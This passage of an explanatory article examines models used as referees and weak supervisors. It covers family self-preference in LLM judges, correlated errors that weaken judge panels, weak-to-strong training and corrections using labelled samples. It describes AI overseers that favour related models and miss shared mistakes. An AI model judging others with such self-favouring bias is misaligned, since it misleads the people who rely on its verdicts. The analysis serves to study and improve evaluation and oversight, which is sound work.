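Authorship therefore seems to matter less than the early studies suggested. This only partly reassures anyone measuring a capability gap, because a referee that approves its own wrong answers and another model's equally often shows no self-preference but still lets both players win games they should have lost. The other model may have made the same mistake, so the control can remove the effect of shared errors along with the effect of chance. Roytburg and colleagues' results are thus compatible with a large affinity bias.

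### Comparing referees instead of players

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether a model favours text written by other models in its family. They used four families of open models, and each family judged every pairing of the four on 194 prompts, in both orders. If the two orders produced different winners, each side got half a win.

The difference between a referee's support for its own family and its support for the others mostly reflected which family wrote better answers, rather than bias. Across the four families, the difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family's answers. By this measure, Qwen, whose answers were the strongest according to the whole panel, favoured its own family by 16.0 points, while Yi, whose answers were the weakest, disfavoured its own by 0.4.

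Awuni and colleagues instead kept the player fixed and compared referees. All four referees judged the same answers, so if Yi's own referee gives Yi more wins than the other three do, the quality of Yi's answers can't be the reason. The last column of the table gives this difference in Elo points.

| Player's family | Win rate, same-family referee | Win rate, other referees | Difference in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
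| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 23 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 54 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 59 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 53 |

Every family did better with its own referee, by 6.7 percentage points on average. On a subset of comparisons where two human annotators had agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict to the statistical model didn't reduce the effect. But the annotators often disagreed, so small differences in quality that they missed could still contribute to the effect.

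These figures may understate the preference. The referees chose different winners in the two orders 55 per cent of the time, and each of those comparisons counted as a tie even if the referee had a preference. Among the comparisons where order made no difference, the average lift was 21.1 points, but Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a corrected estimate because these comparisons came disproportionately from some referees and pairings.

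Familiarity may explain much of the effect. On average, referees gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure of predictability to their model, the same-family coefficient fell by 61 per cent. They don't claim that familiarity causes that share of the effect, since whatever makes a text predictable to a referee might also lead the referee to rate it higher.

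### What a bias does to a rating

Suppose two players are equally good but a referee awards one of them 60 per cent of their games. The Elo formula turns this into a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 70 points

although the true gap is zero. After 1,000 games, the standard error is about 11 points, so the false lead looks highly significant.

A referee's bias changes the gap between two players only if it favours one more than the other, so it distorts the gap most when one player resembles the referee and the other doesn't. For players of similar strength, even a small bias can decide which ranks higher. Awuni and colleagues note that their average lift of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard refereed by a model. The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

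The Qwen case suggests how large the distortion can be. If each question counts as an opponent, accuracies of 51 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for the small Qwen model put Llama about 70 Elo points ahead. The referee's scores of 67 per cent for Llama and 71 per cent for Qwen put Llama about 33 points behind. The gap shifts by roughly 100 points, although some of the shift may come from the difference between multiple-choice and free-text answers.

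Whether similarity distorts the gap depends on how a win is defined. If a player wins whenever the referee approves its answer, the referee's bias makes a similar player look stronger than it is. If an answer key decides whether the referee was right, similarity makes the referee weaker against that player, and the gap correctly reflects this. Suppose a referee approves 30 per cent of an unrelated player's wrong answers and 40 per cent of a related player's. Counting each wrong answer as a game, the referee is 147 points ahead of the unrelated player and 70 ahead of the related one. The two players may be equally capable, but the related one is harder for this referee to oversee. The only mistake would be to apply the 70-point gap to a different referee.

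### Where difference helps

Similarity also matters when a weaker model supplies the labels for training a stronger one. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment of Burns and colleagues with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. Students gained more from the training when they were less similar to their supervisor at the start, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

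Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy, because a student has more to gain from a supervisor that is further ahead of it on the task. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation falls to −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12 per cent of the remaining variation. Difference alone doesn't help either, since a supervisor that answered at random would be very unlike its student and would teach it nothing.

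A student benefits from a supervisor that is right where the student is wrong. Goel and colleagues separated this effect from the original explanation, which is that training brings out knowledge the student already has. They trained each student on its supervisor's labels and, separately, on correct labels, to show what it could do with perfect supervision. They then sorted the test questions by which model got them right. On questions that the student trained on correct labels got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9 per cent of the time, so it must have had that knowledge already. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2 per cent of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor,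 although lucky guesses could account for some of it.

This changes the estimate of how much room for improvement remains. The table shows average accuracies over all tasks and pairs.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Old ceiling: student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| New ceiling, including what only the supervisor knows | 89.2% |

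The usual way to express success is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers:

share recovered = (trained student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

This is 3.3/7.1, or about 46 per cent, under the old ceiling and 3.3/10.0, or 33 per cent, under the new one. The training was the same in both cases, so any such percentage depends partly on what one thinks the student could have learned. The new ceiling may also be unreachable, because the student would have to know when to trust its supervisor over its own knowledge.

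### Are models' mistakes converging?

Both results are reasons to choose referees and supervisors that differ from the models they oversee, but such models may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend. Mamba models, which use an alternative to the standard transformer architecture, did not appear different enough to break the trend.

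Part of this trend may be an artefact of the measure. CAPA is lower for models that spread their probability over several answers, and weak models probably do this more than strong ones. Kim and colleagues used a measure based only on each model's chosen answer and still found more correlated errors among accurate models, so confidence can't be the whole explanation. They add that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, and better models may tend to choose those. The trend could also depend on the choice of baseline, which made a large difference in Jo and colleagues' tests.

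More recent models show a similar pattern when they act as referees. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test with an answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different developer, were right 92 per cent of the time on average. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models that were right 66 per cent of the time.

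Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this. When the key is wrong, every referee that gives the true answer appears to make the same error. Suppose three referees each disagree with the key on 8 per cent of questions, and the key is wrong on 3 per cent. If the referees are right on all of that 3 per cent and make their real errors independently, the measured correlation is still 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors hardly changed the correlation among their open models, but those models make so many real errors that a few false ones matter little. On a second dataset, about safety, the three frontier models agreed with the labels only 71 per cent of the time, and the correlation was 0.60. The models may apply a similar standard of safety that differs from the annotators'.

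### Panels of referees

One might hope to cancel out the biases of individual referees by taking a vote. How well this works depends on how far their errors coincide. If k referees have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average error rate is as uncertain as that of

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent referees. With no correlation, n_eff equals k. With any positive correlation, it can never exceed 1/ρ, however many referees join the panel.

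*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It took the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent referees, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent referees with the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

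The panel also failed to do clearly better than its best member:

| Task | Panel | Best single referee |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because identifying the best referee requires an answer key. On the first set, the average member was right only 67.5 per cent of the time, so the panel would have been a better choice than a referee picked blindly. The case for a panel is much weaker once a labelled sample exists.

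In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found the same with small models. They formed all ten possible three-member panels from their five best referees. The best panel was right 89.61 per cent of the time and the best single referee, Phi-4, 89.55 per cent. The gain of 0.06 percentage points is about half a standard error, and choosing the best of ten panels after seeing the results would tend to exaggerate it. But the referees could see the correct answer and only had to decide whether the player's answer matched it. Referees that rely on their own knowledge have more opportunity to make the same mistake, so this experiment can't show how panels of them would perform.

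Mixing strong and weak referees adds more independent information. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of frontier and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding the five small models to six frontier ones raised n_eff from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the odd number of voters, since six can tie and the researchers counted ties as errors. The three frontier models from different developers were more accurate still, at 93.3 per cent, with an n_eff of only 1.4. A more independent panel isn't necessarily more accurate, because the added members may be worse.

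Voting among a panel of model referees can't remove a bias that they all share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model referees' ratings of how wordy a text is had a correlation of 0.87 with the text's length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. A larger panel would estimate the models' shared opinion more precisely, but wouldn't bring that opinion closer to the human one.

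Shared errors also make ratings based on panel votes look too certain. Hossain and colleagues had ten referees vote on 100 pairs of responses. Counting all 1,000 votes as independent made the difference between the two systems statistically significant, but counting each pair once did not. In repeated samples from one category of questions, the same discrepancy appeared 28 per cent of the time. Bootstrapping over the questions rather than the votes avoids the problem.

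### Choosing a remedy

Choosing a referee from another developer is the easiest remedy, and it avoids the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, but it does much less to reduce shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of frontier referees from different developers, and 0.40 between those of three Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies. Using a different kind of automated judge may not be enough either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the errors of specialised decision models were correlated with those of ordinary language models.

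Knowing who developed a model also reveals little about where its training data came from. Awuni and colleagues mention preference leakage, which arises when the referee is related to the model that generated the players' training data. A player can resemble another company's referee because it was trained on that referee's writing.

Publishing the similarity between each referee and player next to the score would reveal such cases, whatever their cause. Measuring similarity requires only that both models answer the same questions. Readers could then discount a narrow win by the player that most resembles the referee, but they wouldn't know by how much.

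A regression could subtract the part of the score that similarity predicts, but this may also remove real ability, for the same reasons that the partial correlations are hard to interpret. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead uses the verdicts of three other models as the standard of quality when measuring a referee's self-preference. This corrects for a bias peculiar to one referee, but not for a bias that the three models share with it.

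A labelled sample provides a firmer correction. If a referee approves a share TPR of right answers and a share FPR of wrong ones, a player's accuracy is

accuracy = (approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The referee's error rates must be measured separately for each player. Suppose two players, one related to the referee and one unrelated, are each right half the time, and the referee approves 90 per cent of each player's right answers. It approves 30 per cent of the unrelated player's wrong answers but 45 per cent of the related player's, so their overall approval rates are 60 and 67.5 per cent. Correcting the related player's approval rate with the error rates for the unrelated player gives an accuracy of 62.5 per cent, which is 12.5 points too high. Correcting it with the error rates for the related player gives the true accuracy of 50 per cent.

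Kohli says Florian Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that when a referee is no more capable than the player, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. If estimating a strong player's accuracy by hand would take 1,000 labelled answers, adding a weaker referee's verdicts would still leave at least 500 to label.
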